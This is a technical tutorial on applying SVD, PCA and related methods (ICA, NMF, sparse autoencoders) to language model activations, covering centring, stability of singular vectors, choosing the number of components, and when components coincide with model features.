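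However, a long mean doesn't guarantee that v_2 matches PC1. If you stretch μ = (1, 2) without limit, v_1 converges to the mean's direction, but v_2 converges to (2, −1)/√5, whose cosine with PC1 is only 0.89. The singular vectors have to be orthogonal, so v_2 can't contain the part of PC1 that lies along the mean. Since centring takes almost no computation, there is little reason to approximate it by dropping v_1.

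### What happens in language models

The folk claim holds up well on real activations. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, using activations from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at several stages of training. The cosine between the mean and v_1 approached 0.99 in the deepest layer, and it was often close to 1 in other layers and at earlier stages.

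The mean's coordinate on any singular vector is the average of the tokens' coordinates on it. Cao and colleagues found that nearly all tokens had positive projections onto the mean direction, while their projections onto v_2 had mixed signs and largely cancelled. The mean's share of the total energy generally grew during training. The pattern was much weaker for gradients of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs, so it may not hold for every matrix extracted from a model.

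Something similar happens in the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that converts the final activation into scores for possible next tokens. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that the mean of these rows aligns almost perfectly with the matrix's top right singular vector in three trained models with one to seven billion parameters.

*HARP* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses the first singular vector of a layer's uncentred hidden states and describes it as their "dominant direction of variation". If those hidden states resemble the ones Cao and colleagues measured, the vector mostly reflects their mean rather than their variation. *HARP* also calls it a "universal representation", which seems a better description.

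Centring won't necessarily leave you with a balanced set of components. In the small language model Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that PC1 explains over 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7, even though the calculation uses centred data. In untrained copies of the model, the figure is about 4 to 5%. (Massive activations, which are very large values at a few tokens and coordinates, can produce this kind of dominance.)

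Centring can also affect sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries of many directions, few of which are active on any one input. Some directions may never become active, and these are called dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that centring the activations of Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, reduced the share of dead directions before training from 96% to 73%. The remaining 73% were dead because the variance was still concentrated in a few components.

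### Other ways to prepare the rows and columns

The mean is only one of the things you can change before decomposing. This table applies several common choices to the same four tokens.

| Preparation | Second moments along the two axes | First direction | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 10 | second axis | 71% |
| Subtract the mean | 4 and 1 | first axis | 80% |
| Scale each row to length one | 0.35 and 0.65 | second axis | 65% |
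| Scale rows, then subtract the mean | 0.35 and 0.009 | first axis | 98% |
| Subtract the mean, then scale rows | 0.8 and 0.2 | first axis | 80% |
| Subtract the mean, then standardise coordinates | 1 and 1 | none (tie) | 50% |

The Eckart–Young theorem holds in every row of the table, but for a different matrix each time.

Researchers usually subtract one mean per layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for instance, subtracts a layer's average over sentences in two languages before running PCA. But activations can differ systematically with a token's position in the text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so PCA with a single mean may use some components to describe position. Subtracting a separate mean for each position removes the average differences between positions.

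The covariance matrix is the average covariance within positions plus the covariance of the position means. Subtracting each position's own mean removes the second part. Whether you want that depends on whether position is one of the features you are looking for.

You can also group rows by problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this with activations for the same problems in several languages. For each problem, it subtracts the average over the translations, which removes what they have in common. It then scales the remainders to length one, centres them and applies SVD to find directions related to language.

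Scaling each activation to length one removes the extra influence of long activations, so v_1 maximises the average squared cosine with the tokens. This makes sense for the residual stream because transformer layers rescale each token's vector before processing it, so its original length has little effect on their output. The effect of scaling can be large. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 64% of the variance at the last layer but only 6% after the model's final normalisation, although that step may also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor.

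Scaling rows doesn't replace centring. If all activations share a large mean vector, the cosines between them are high whatever their lengths. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used such cosines in regressions that relate a model's hidden states to its word associations. Centring first raised the average R² of the baseline regression from 0.49 to 0.57. The order also matters, because rescaling centred rows generally makes their mean nonzero again.

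**Standardising coordinates** means dividing each column by its standard deviation after centring, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. Statisticians do this when variables have different units, because the choice of units would otherwise affect the components. Cadima (1992), in *Topics in descriptive Principal Component Analysis*, calls this dependence on scale arguably PCA's main drawback. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the components of the two matrices are not directly related, and that the correlation matrix often needs more components to explain the same share of variance.

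Standardising residual stream activations makes their principal components depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates. Without standardising, the components rotate with the stream. Standardising is easier to defend in the hidden layer of an MLP because that layer has a privileged basis.

Standardising also gives each component two directions in activation space. Let D be the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and w a component of the standardised data. To measure a token's coordinate, you take the dot product of its centred activation with D⁻¹w, but to reconstruct the activation you add multiples of Dw. These vectors generally point in different directions, so anyone steering a model with a standardised component has to choose between them.

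Whitening multiplies the centred activations by S^(−1/2), where S is their covariance matrix, which gives every direction a variance of 1. The singular values are then all equal, so SVD can't single out any direction. Researchers therefore use whitening to prepare data for other methods. Independent component analysis, for example, looks for directions along which the distribution is far from a bell curve, and whitening keeps differences in variance from affecting that search.

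### When to leave the data uncentred

Centring is the right default if you want to find properties that distinguish one token from another. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) gives the usual reason. It models each activation as a large bias vector common to all inputs plus input-dependent parts, and the bias contains nothing specific to the dataset you are studying.

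Sometimes, however, the origin carries information. Many MLP layers have hidden activations that are never negative, and zero means that a neuron is off. Honeine notes that centring destroys this non-negativity, and with it the guarantee that, under mild conditions, the top singular vector has only positive entries and so can be read as a typical pattern of activity. How far the data lie from the origin may also be of interest, as Honeine mentions for images taken at many wavelengths.

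Plain SVD is also correct when you want to replace activations with low-rank versions and have nowhere to store a constant vector, because PCA's error figures hold only if you add the mean back. Centring is wrong when the mean is the signal, which can happen when each row is already a difference between two paired activations, as *HeadEdit* (2026) describes.

Subtracting the mean can also hide a feature, because what counts as constant depends on the sample. Suppose you collect activations only from English text, and the model has a feature for English that is equally strong on every token. The feature's contribution goes entirely into μ, so PCA can't find it. Plain SVD wouldn't isolate it either, because v_1 would mix it with everything else the tokens share. If you then collect a French sample and centre each sample on its own mean, you remove the difference between the languages. Subtracting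 one common mean from the combined sample keeps that difference.

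## How stable are the singular vectors, and which of them are noise?

A second sample of text from the same source would give somewhat different singular vectors. In this section, the "true" components are the ones you would get from unlimited text of the same kind, though even these may not be features.

### What is arbitrary even with unlimited text

The sign of each singular vector is arbitrary, so the coordinates may switch signs between software packages, as Jolliffe and Cadima warn. This matters most when you average vectors, such as PC1 from ten batches of text, because vectors with opposite signs can cancel. To avoid this, you can first flip any vector whose dot product with a common reference is negative.

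If σ_2 = σ_3, only the plane spanned by v_2 and v_3 is unique. Any two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane are valid singular vectors, and rounding errors determine which pair the software returns. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near-ties are hard to avoid among the later components, where hundreds of singular values fall in a small range. When values are nearly tied, a slight change in the data can rotate their singular vectors among themselves, much as if the values were equal.

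### How far a small change can turn a direction

Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved the standard bound on this effect in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that is easier to use. Let S be the true covariance matrix and Ŝ the one computed from your sample. If gap_j is the difference between the j-th eigenvalue of S and its nearest neighbour, the angle θ_j between the true and the computed component satisfies

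sin θ_j ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖_2 / gap_j.

The bound holds for any two symmetric matrices, so you can also swap their roles and use the gap between the sample eigenvalues, which you know.

Suppose S = diag(1.00, 0.98), and sampling adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries, a perturbation with spectral norm 0.01. The top eigenvector turns by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/0.02 = 1, so θ = 22.5°. If the second eigenvalue were 0.50, the same perturbation would give tan 2θ = 0.04 and turn the eigenvector by only 1.1°. The bound in that case is 2.3°, about twice the actual angle.

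For the near-tie, the bound only limits the sine to at most 1, which is true of any sine. No better guarantee is possible for perturbations of about this size, because subtracting 0.011 from the first eigenvalue and adding it to the second would reverse their order and turn the top eigenvector by 90°.

Suppose we add a third direction with an eigenvalue of 0.10. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the corresponding bound for the subspace of the top k components. The only gap in this bound is between eigenvalues k and k + 1, which is 0.88 for k = 2. A perturbation of 0.01 can therefore tilt the plane of the first two components by at most 1.3°, even though it can rotate the axes within the plane by a large angle. You can then trust a claim about the plane, but separate labels for PC1 and PC2 would describe chance features of the sample.

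### Noise from a finite sample

If the number of dimensions d stays fixed while the number of independent samples n grows, the computed components converge to the true ones. *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) describes what happens when d and n are of similar size, where the behavior depends on the ratio γ = d/n.

Suppose first that the data are pure noise, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The nonzero sample eigenvalues then fall between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the ratio of dimensions to samples. With twice as many samples as dimensions, they run from about 0.09 to 2.9. PC1 therefore appears to have nearly three times the average variance, even though every direction has the same true variance.

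The spiked covariance model adds one real direction. Each activation consists of noise with variance 1 in every direction, plus a random amount with variance ℓ along a unit vector u. For large d and n, PCA can detect u only if ℓ exceeds √γ. Above this threshold, the squared cosine between PC1 and u is

cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ).

Below it, PC1 is almost perpendicular to u and contains no information about it.

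If γ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, u has twice the variance of any direction orthogonal to it. Here ℓ is above the threshold of 0.71, but the squared cosine between u and the top sample eigenvector is only 0.5/1.5, or one third, so they are 55° apart. The top sample eigenvalue is also biased upwards. By the formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), it is about (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) = 3, although the true variance along u is 2.

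Studies that use one activation per prompt often have far fewer samples than dimensions. With 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, γ is 16 and the threshold is 4.

| Extra variance ℓ | True share of total variance | Squared cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12% | 0 | 90° |
| 8 | 0.22% | 0.25 | 60° |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.75 | 30° |
| 145 | 3.4% | 0.90 | 18° |

256 prompts are enough to find a direction that accounts for several per cent of the variance, if the rest is uniform noise. The later components are more doubtful. In a pure-noise matrix of the same shape, the first principal component accounts for about 0.6% of the sample variance, so a component with a similar share needs other evidence that it isn't noise.

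With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, γ is 0.0008 and the threshold is 0.028, so sampling noise would be negligible if the tokens were independent. But tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a style, and Johnstone and Paul note that observations are often correlated in practice. The layer-by-layer figures for Pythia-160M in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* come from 65,705 activations but only 88 articles. The threshold would be 0.11 if all of these tokens were independent, and 3.0 if the tokens within each article were identical. For a property that varies mainly between articles, such as topic, the right threshold may be closer to 3.0. PC1 is too dominant in that model for this to matter, but a weak component that looks like a topic could easily reflect a few long articles.

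### How many components to keep

Most rules for choosing k try to separate signal from noise, but it isn't obvious what counts as noise in a network's activations. Ordinarily, activations contain no measurement error, since running the same text again gives the same numbers apart from rounding. People treat everything outside the top components as noise, but this may include hundreds of weaker features. There is no reason to expect this remainder to have equal variance in every direction or to be independent across tokens.

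A **variance threshold** keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, without testing whether they are noise. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common, if subjective, cut-off. In the pure-noise example with 256 prompts, a 70% threshold would keep roughly 150 components. It can also keep too few. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that PC1 alone holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, so the same threshold would usually keep only one component.

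A **scree plot** shows the singular values in decreasing order, and you keep those to the left of the "elbow" where the curve flattens. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, explain why this can work. If the data are a low-rank signal plus independent noise of equal variance, the noise singular values end at a sharp upper edge, where the elbow appears. If the signal fades gradually into ever weaker features, there is no sharp edge, and different people will place the elbow differently.

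Permutation tests, also known as parallel analysis, compare the singular values of the activations with those of data that has only chance correlations between coordinates. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the original version, in which John Horn (1965) simulated independent data with the same variances as the real data. In the popular later version, you shuffle the entries within each column of the activation matrix independently, which keeps the distribution of every coordinate but breaks the correlations between them. You repeat the shuffle many times and keep the first component if its singular value exceeds, say, 95% of the top singular values of the shuffled matrices. You then compare the second singular value with the second singular values of the shuffled matrices, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails.

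*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that this procedure finds sufficiently large components if the samples are independent, d is not small compared with n, and each component involves many coordinates. Activations can violate all three conditions. A component that lies almost entirely along one coordinate violates the last, and the test can miss it because shuffling a column doesn't change its variance. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates, so the test could miss the largest component in the layer. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

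A strong component can also hide weaker ones. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated 2,000 samples of 200 variables with 12 real components. Raising the strength of one component from 3 to 18 increased the singular values of the shuffled matrices, which raised the cut-off that the other 11 had to pass. Heavy-tailed noise had a similar effect. As a remedy, Jha replaces each entry with its rank within its column before running the test, which limits the influence of extreme values.

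The test can also err in the other direction. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real component and noise that is much larger in some parts of the matrix than in others. Shuffling spreads the large noise over all the rows, which lowers the top singular values of the shuffled matrix, and the test selects 11 components. The paper's method instead flips the sign of each entry at random, which leaves the large entries in place, and it correctly selects one component. If you use 19 sets of flips and require the original singular value to exceed all 19 results, the chance of finding a component in pure noise is at most 5%. This guarantee requires independent noise entries with symmetric distributions. A variant for noise that is dependent within blocks might suit tokens grouped by document.

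The **Gavish–Donoho threshold** is the simplest rule. For a square n-by-n matrix with noise of unknown size, you keep the singular values above 2.858 times the median. If you know the noise's standard deviation ε, the threshold is (4/√3)√n ε, or about 2.31√n ε. This is higher than the 2√n ε that noise alone reaches, because components just above that level have singular vectors rotated far from the true directions, and including one can cause about five times as much error as leaving it out.

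For a matrix with far more tokens than coordinates, the factor falls to about √2, so the rule keeps directions with more than twice the median variance. It discards weaker directions because keeping one also keeps the noise along it, which outweighs the signal when ℓ is below 1. Rotation is no longer the reason, since so many samples determine the directions well. With a million independent tokens from GPT-2 Small, PCA would recover a direction with ℓ = 0.2 at a squared cosine of 0.98 with the true direction, yet the rule would discard it. The rule therefore makes sense for cleaning up the matrix, but not for finding directions. It also assumes that the median singular value reflects noise, which is doubtful for activations.

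### Checking the components on new data

A more direct test is to check which components reappear in a second sample, as Eckart and Young proposed for test scores. We split the documents into two random halves, keeping each document whole, and run PCA on each half. If the columns of V_1 and V_2 are the top k components from the two halves, then V_1ᵀV_2 contains the cosine between each component from the first half and each component from the second. If each row has one entry near 1 or −1, the individual axes are stable, though their order may differ. If the large entries form a block, the singular values of V_1ᵀV_2 show whether the subspace is stable, because they are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. For example, if PC1 and PC2 in the second half are rotated by 45° within their plane, all four cosines are 0.71 in absolute value but both singular values are 1,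 so the plane is stable even though its axes are not.

The baseline for these numbers is the overlap expected by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d, or 0.065 for 50 components in 768 dimensions. As k approaches d, this average approaches 1 for any two subspaces.

Comparing split halves tends to understate how accurate the full-sample components are. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between the two estimates of a component is roughly the product of their cosines with the true direction, so a cosine of 0.5 between the halves suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. Halving the sample also doubles γ. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, each half has γ = 1 and a threshold of 1, so the two halves would give almost unrelated directions,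 even though the full-sample component would have a squared cosine of one third with the true direction.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports a split-half test of sentiment directions in four language models. The directions were difference-in-means vectors, but the same check applies to singular vectors. Each language had 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics, with each topic kept within one half. The average cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Linear probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language, with 62.5% accuracy where the cosine was lowest (0.10). Successful classification is therefore weak evidence that a direction is reproducible.

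Bootstrapping, in which you draw a new sample of the same size from your data with replacement, is a more lenient test. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes trained on 32 pairs of texts in 2,048 dimensions. Each probe is retrained on 200 resamples, and its direction counts as stable if the average cosine with the original is above 0.8. But each resample reuses much of the original data, including its noise. For a difference-in-means vector, 32 pairs of pure high-dimensional noise would give an average cosine of about 0.71, only 0.09 below the cut-off. Vectors computed from independent halves of that noise would have a cosine of about 0.

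*Neural FOXP2* (2026) applies the bootstrap to a whole subspace and scores its stability as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles. This handles rotations within the subspace correctly, but the average can hide a lost direction. If nine of ten directions reappear exactly and the tenth is perpendicular to the original subspace, the score is 0.9. The largest angle is also worth reporting.

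Agreement between samples can also come from an uninteresting property they share. At one layer of the AfroLlama model, Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.94 for Yoruba, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a sentence-length direction. Smoothly varying data can likewise produce wave-like components that reappear reliably.

Random splits can't reveal that a singular vector comes from an artifact present in both halves, so you have to change the data deliberately, for example by matching sentence lengths or removing particular tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that leaving out the first token position lowers PC1's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. Both halves of a random split would have contained those first tokens and given similar estimates of PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% without the first position, so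 the dominant direction must have another source.

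## When do the top singular vectors coincide with the model's features?

A singular vector can reappear in every sample of text and still not be a feature direction. The case for treating singular vectors as features is strongest when a layer has few features. Suppose the model writes k features into a d-dimensional space, with k well below d. Every activation then lies in the k-dimensional subspace that the feature directions span, no matter how many tokens you collect. Hänni and colleagues point out that it would be quite surprising for so many activations to lie in such a small subspace, and suggest finding the features by looking for a small set of directions whose span contains them all.

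If the strengths of the k features vary enough to fill the subspace, the singular values from SVD drop to zero after the k-th, which gives the number of features, and the first k singular vectors span the same subspace as the features. SVD takes little compute, needs no labels and can't get stuck in a local optimum. The top vectors also carry the most energy, so if the model writes its important features strongly, those features should come first.

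However, the subspace has infinitely many sets of axes, and SVD returns the orthogonal set ordered by energy. Whether the axes match the feature directions depends on the angles between those directions and how often the features occur together.

### The conditions for exact recovery

Write each activation as x = a_1f_1 + … + a_mf_m = Fa, where the columns of F are the feature directions and a lists their strengths on that token. If E stands for the average over tokens, the second-moment matrix is

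M = E[xxᵀ] = E[F aaᵀ Fᵀ] = F E[aaᵀ] Fᵀ.

The diagonal of E[aaᵀ] holds each feature's energy, E[a_i²]. The other entries are the cross-moments, E[a_i a_j], which measure how much two features are active together.

Suppose the feature directions are orthonormal and every cross-moment is zero. Then M = E[a_1²] f_1f_1ᵀ + … + E[a_m²] f_mf_mᵀ, and multiplying by a feature direction gives

M f_i = E[a_i²] f_i.

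Every feature direction is therefore an eigenvector of M, with its energy as the eigenvalue. If the energies all differ, SVD returns the feature directions, up to sign, in decreasing order of energy.

Recovering a full set of linearly independent features requires all of these conditions. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always orthogonal, so SVD can't recover features that aren't. If the features are orthonormal eigenvectors, then f_iᵀMf_j = E[a_i a_j] must be zero for every pair. If two features have the same energy, SVD can equally well return any rotation of them within their plane. But a single feature f_1 is a singular vector if it is orthogonal to the other features and its cross-moments with them are zero, no matter how much the others overlap.

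The condition on cross-moments is hard to meet if strengths are non-negative. People usually assume they are, since a property is either absent or present to some degree. The product a_i a_j is then never negative, so its average is zero only if the two features never appear on the same token. Even independent features fail the condition, because E[a_i a_j] = E[a_i]E[a_j], which is positive.

For example, suppose two orthonormal features of strength 1 occur independently, the first on 50% of tokens and the second on 20%. Their energies are 0.5 and 0.2, and their cross-moment is 0.1. The first singular vector then points 17° away from the first feature, towards the second. Centring fixes this by replacing E[aaᵀ] with the covariance matrix of the strengths, which is diagonal for independent features, so PCA returns both features exactly.

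With more features, the error in the uncentred version gets much larger. Suppose 100 orthonormal features each occur independently, with strength 1, on 10% of tokens. The direction of their sum has an eigenvalue of 1.09, and every direction at right angles to it has 0.09. The first singular vector is an equal mixture of all 100 features, with a cosine of only 0.1 with each. Centring removes the mixture, but it leaves 100 equal eigenvalues of 0.09, so PCA can't identify the features either.

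Centring can also hide features. Suppose two orthonormal features are mutually exclusive, such as two languages, and one is active on 70% of tokens and the other on the remaining 30%. Their cross-moment is zero, so plain SVD recovers both. But their covariance is −0.21, so PCA returns only the difference between them. A real layer presumably has both independent and mutually exclusive features, so neither centred nor uncentred data would be right for all of them.

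### Two features 60 degrees apart

Now suppose two unit feature directions are 60° apart, and each is active alone, with strength 1, on half of the tokens. The second-moment matrix is ½f_1f_1ᵀ + ½f_2f_2ᵀ. Since f_1 · f_2 = ½,

M(f_1 + f_2) = 0.75 (f_1 + f_2)

M(f_1 − f_2) = 0.25 (f_1 − f_2).

Plain SVD returns the sum and the difference of the features. The sum points in the direction of the mean, and every token has the same coordinate, 0.87, along it. PCA subtracts the mean and returns only the difference, which explains 100% of the variance. Neither method returns a feature, although both reconstruct every token perfectly.

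PC1 would still pass most tests. It separates the two kinds of token without error, so a person could label its two ends correctly. Steering with it would also work, because f_1 − f_2 has length one, and adding it to a token whose activation is f_2 gives exactly f_1. The label would be wrong on text with neither property, where steering with PC1 adds the first feature and a negative amount of the second, which may never otherwise occur in the model. Similarly, the axis that Lu and colleagues labelled as running from role-playing to Assistant-like could be one feature or the difference between two, and you can't determine which from its share of the variance.

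The singular vectors are closer to the features when one feature is much stronger. If f_1 has twice the energy of f_2, the first singular vector is 15° from f_1 and the second is 45° from f_2. If f_1 has ten times the energy, these angles fall to 2.6° and 33°. In this example, even when the first singular vector almost matches f_1, the second is still at least 30° from f_2, because it must be perpendicular to the first.

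The bound from Yu and colleagues extends this to any number of features. Let e be the energy of f_1, and let r be the most energy that the other features together contribute along any single direction. If the cross-moments between f_1 and the other features are zero, the angle θ between f_1 and the first singular vector satisfies sin θ ≤ 2r/e. With e = 10r, the angle is at most about 11.5°.

A singular vector is probably most likely to match a feature when that feature dominates the data. Researchers can arrange this by choosing inputs that differ mainly in one property. On ordinary text, the dominant direction is often the mean activation or a result of massive activations.

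### More features than dimensions

If a layer represents more than d features, their directions can't all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues gave this idea, superposition, its current form, and showed that training can produce it in small networks. (They note that others had considered it before.)

Each of their networks compressed a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct x from h. The linear version output WᵀWx + b, where b is a learned constant vector. The other version also set negative outputs to zero, an operation called ReLU. In the artificial inputs, each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

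With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. When features were rarely active, it stored more than five, in non-orthogonal directions. The first features to share a dimension did so in pairs, pointing in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two effects. Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature, but overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference adds less error when features are rarely active, because the network can often filter it out. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative b removes small positive interference. A linear network has no such filter, so storing more features than it has dimensions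 never reduces its total error.

SVD can't list all the features of a layer in superposition, and the directions it does return needn't be features either. For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120° apart. If each is active alone on a third of the tokens, with strength 1, then

M = ⅓ (f_1f_1ᵀ + f_2f_2ᵀ + f_3f_3ᵀ) = ½ I,

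where I is the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane has energy ½, so SVD has no reason to prefer any of them. The mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. With a finite sample, chance decides which axes come out.

If the first feature occurs on 36% of tokens and the others on 32% each, the energies become 0.52 and 0.48. The first singular vector is now exactly f_1, but the second points along the difference between f_2 and f_3, which is 30° from f_2. The singular values don't show which vector is a feature and which is a contrast between two features.

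It isn't certain how much of this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can also happen when a layer has no more features than neurons. Methods that look for superposed features can find interpretable directions even without superposition. The number of directions they return is not evidence either, because the researcher chooses it in advance.

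### Rare features

The energy of a feature is its average squared strength over all tokens, including those where it is absent. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has an energy of 100/10,000 = 0.01. A feature with strength 1 on half of the tokens has an energy of 0.5, which is 50 times as much. The rare feature would need a strength of about 71 to match that energy. A truncated SVD keeps the k highest-energy directions, so it will drop the rare feature unless k is large, even if that feature detects something important, such as a request for dangerous information.

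Even if you keep every component, variance from other activity hides the rare feature's direction. Suppose all the other activity in GPT-2 Small's residual stream were random variation with variance 1 in each of the 768 directions, and the rare feature added variance of 0.01 along its own direction. With a million independent tokens, PCA can detect added variance only above 0.028, so no component would point towards the feature. PCA would need more than 7.7 million tokens to begin to detect it.

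Variance is a poor measure for finding features that are rare and strong, but this feature is easy to see with a better statistic. On the 100 tokens that contain it, the projection onto its direction is around 10 standard deviations above the mean, which random variation would essentially never produce. The variance of the projections rises by only 1%, but the average fourth power rises by 35%, from 3 to about 4.06.

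### Choosing axes by something other than energy

To fix the axes, SVD assumes that they are orthogonal and ordered by energy. Other methods assume something about the strengths instead.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the strengths are statistically independent and that their distributions aren't bell curves. Suppose the two features at 60° occur independently, each on half of the tokens. The possible activations are then 0, f_1, f_2 and f_1 + f_2. These are the corners of a rhombus whose sides are the features, and PCA returns its diagonals. ICA first centres and whitens the data, which turns the rhombus into a square. It then looks for the rotation that makes the distribution along each axis as unlike a bell curve as possible. The tokens take two values along a side of the square, with an average fourth power of 1, and three values along a diagonal, with an average fourth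 power of 2. The average for a bell curve is 3, so ICA picks the sides. Undoing the whitening gives f_1 and f_2 exactly.

Because the features overlap, measuring a feature and adding it require different vectors. To add the first feature, you add f_1. To measure its strength without picking up the second feature, you project onto f_1 − ½f_2, which is at right angles to f_2 and 30° from f_1. Liu and Han use separate maps for measuring (reading) and adding (writing). SVD can't represent this difference because it always uses the same vector for both.

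Some evidence suggests that non-Gaussianity is relevant to real features. In the three language models that Liu and Han studied, the directions that public sparse autoencoders had learned were much less Gaussian than random directions, although the autoencoders weren't trained to find non-Gaussian directions. Many ICA components were also easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 Small stayed close to zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library, but became active at "bank" in a sentence about depositing a check and stayed active near "withdraw" and "cash".

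ICA has its own limitations. It returns at most d directions, so it can't resolve superposition. Its whitening step removes the ranking of directions by energy. It can't separate two features with normally distributed strengths, because after whitening every rotation of them has the same distribution. It also assumes that features are independent, but real features often aren't. "French" and "Paris", for example, are presumably dependent.

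ICA also needs an iterative search. When Liu and Han ran it on a million unscaled GPT-2 Small activations per layer, only two of 12 layers passed the standard convergence test. They raised this to ten by scaling each activation to length one and accepting a fit when 95% of the components had converged. If a layer still fails, they refit it with fewer components. The search uses a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, so extreme values have less weight than in the rare-feature calculation above.

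Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead fixes the axes by allowing only non-negative strengths and directions with no negative entries, so features can add to one another but never cancel. Hänni and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, in a layer whose activations are never negative, a direction with negative entries could never appear alone. Second, people find it easier to interpret a feature that is present or absent than one that can be present in a negative amount.

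Even with the non-negativity constraint, the factorisation may not be unique. Suppose the two features at 60° lie 15° and 75° from the first coordinate axis. Every token is a non-negative combination of f_1 and f_2, but also of the two coordinate axes, so both factorisations reproduce the activations exactly. Barez and colleagues note that the answer is unique if each feature occurs in a sufficiently pure example. The features are then the edges of the narrowest cone that contains all the activations. Finding the best NMF is computationally intractable in general, so in practice people use a local optimum. They also have to choose the number of features beforehand.

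Ordinary NMF also doesn't fit most language model activations, because they can be negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation to the hidden activations of MLP layers. This method requires non-negative strengths but lets the directions have entries of either sign. The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between updating the directions and the strengths. It keeps only the largest entries of each direction, so that each feature is a small group of neurons. Multiplying a direction by the layer's output weights gives what the group adds to the residual stream.

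Allowing negative entries makes the ambiguity worse, because nothing now stops the cone from widening. The restriction to small groups of neurons must therefore largely determine the axes. The results seem sensible. With 100 features per layer, more than 75% in most layers responded more to text that matched their automatically generated description than to neutral text. Shafran and colleagues also factorised the learned directions, and found that features for JavaScript and Python combined into one for programming.

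### Sparsity and the sparse autoencoder objective

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that only a few features are active on any one token. Unlike ICA, it allows any number of directions, so it can in principle recover features in superposition. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that does this. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the network computes non-negative strengths c from an activation x and uses them to reconstruct it:

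c = ReLU(Gx + b)

x̂ = c_1g_1 + c_2g_2 + … + c_mg_m.

The rows of G are the learned directions g_j, and their number m is a chosen multiple of d. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + α (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m).

The first term is the squared error that SVD also minimises. The second penalises the total strength, with weight α. Each g_j has length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it.

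The penalty distinguishes between sets of axes that reconstruct equally well. In the 60° example with one feature per token, the dictionary {f_1, f_2} describes every token with a total strength of 1. With the singular vectors, the total is 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37, even if the dictionary includes both signs of the second one. By the triangle inequality, any combination of unit vectors that sums to a unit vector has a total strength of at least 1, and only the vector itself achieves exactly 1. For the same reason, the penalty selects the three directions in the 120° example.

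This table compares the methods on the small examples, with every feature at strength 1. In the last column, the dictionary has exactly one entry per feature and the penalty is small.

| Features | Plain SVD | PCA | ICA | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 90°, independent, on 50% and 20% of tokens | first vector 17° off | both | both | both |
| Two at 90°, never together, on 70% and 30% | both | difference only | difference only | both |
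| Two at 60°, never together, on 50% each | sum and difference | difference only | difference only | both |
| Two at 60°, independent, on 50% each | sum and difference | sum and difference | both | both |
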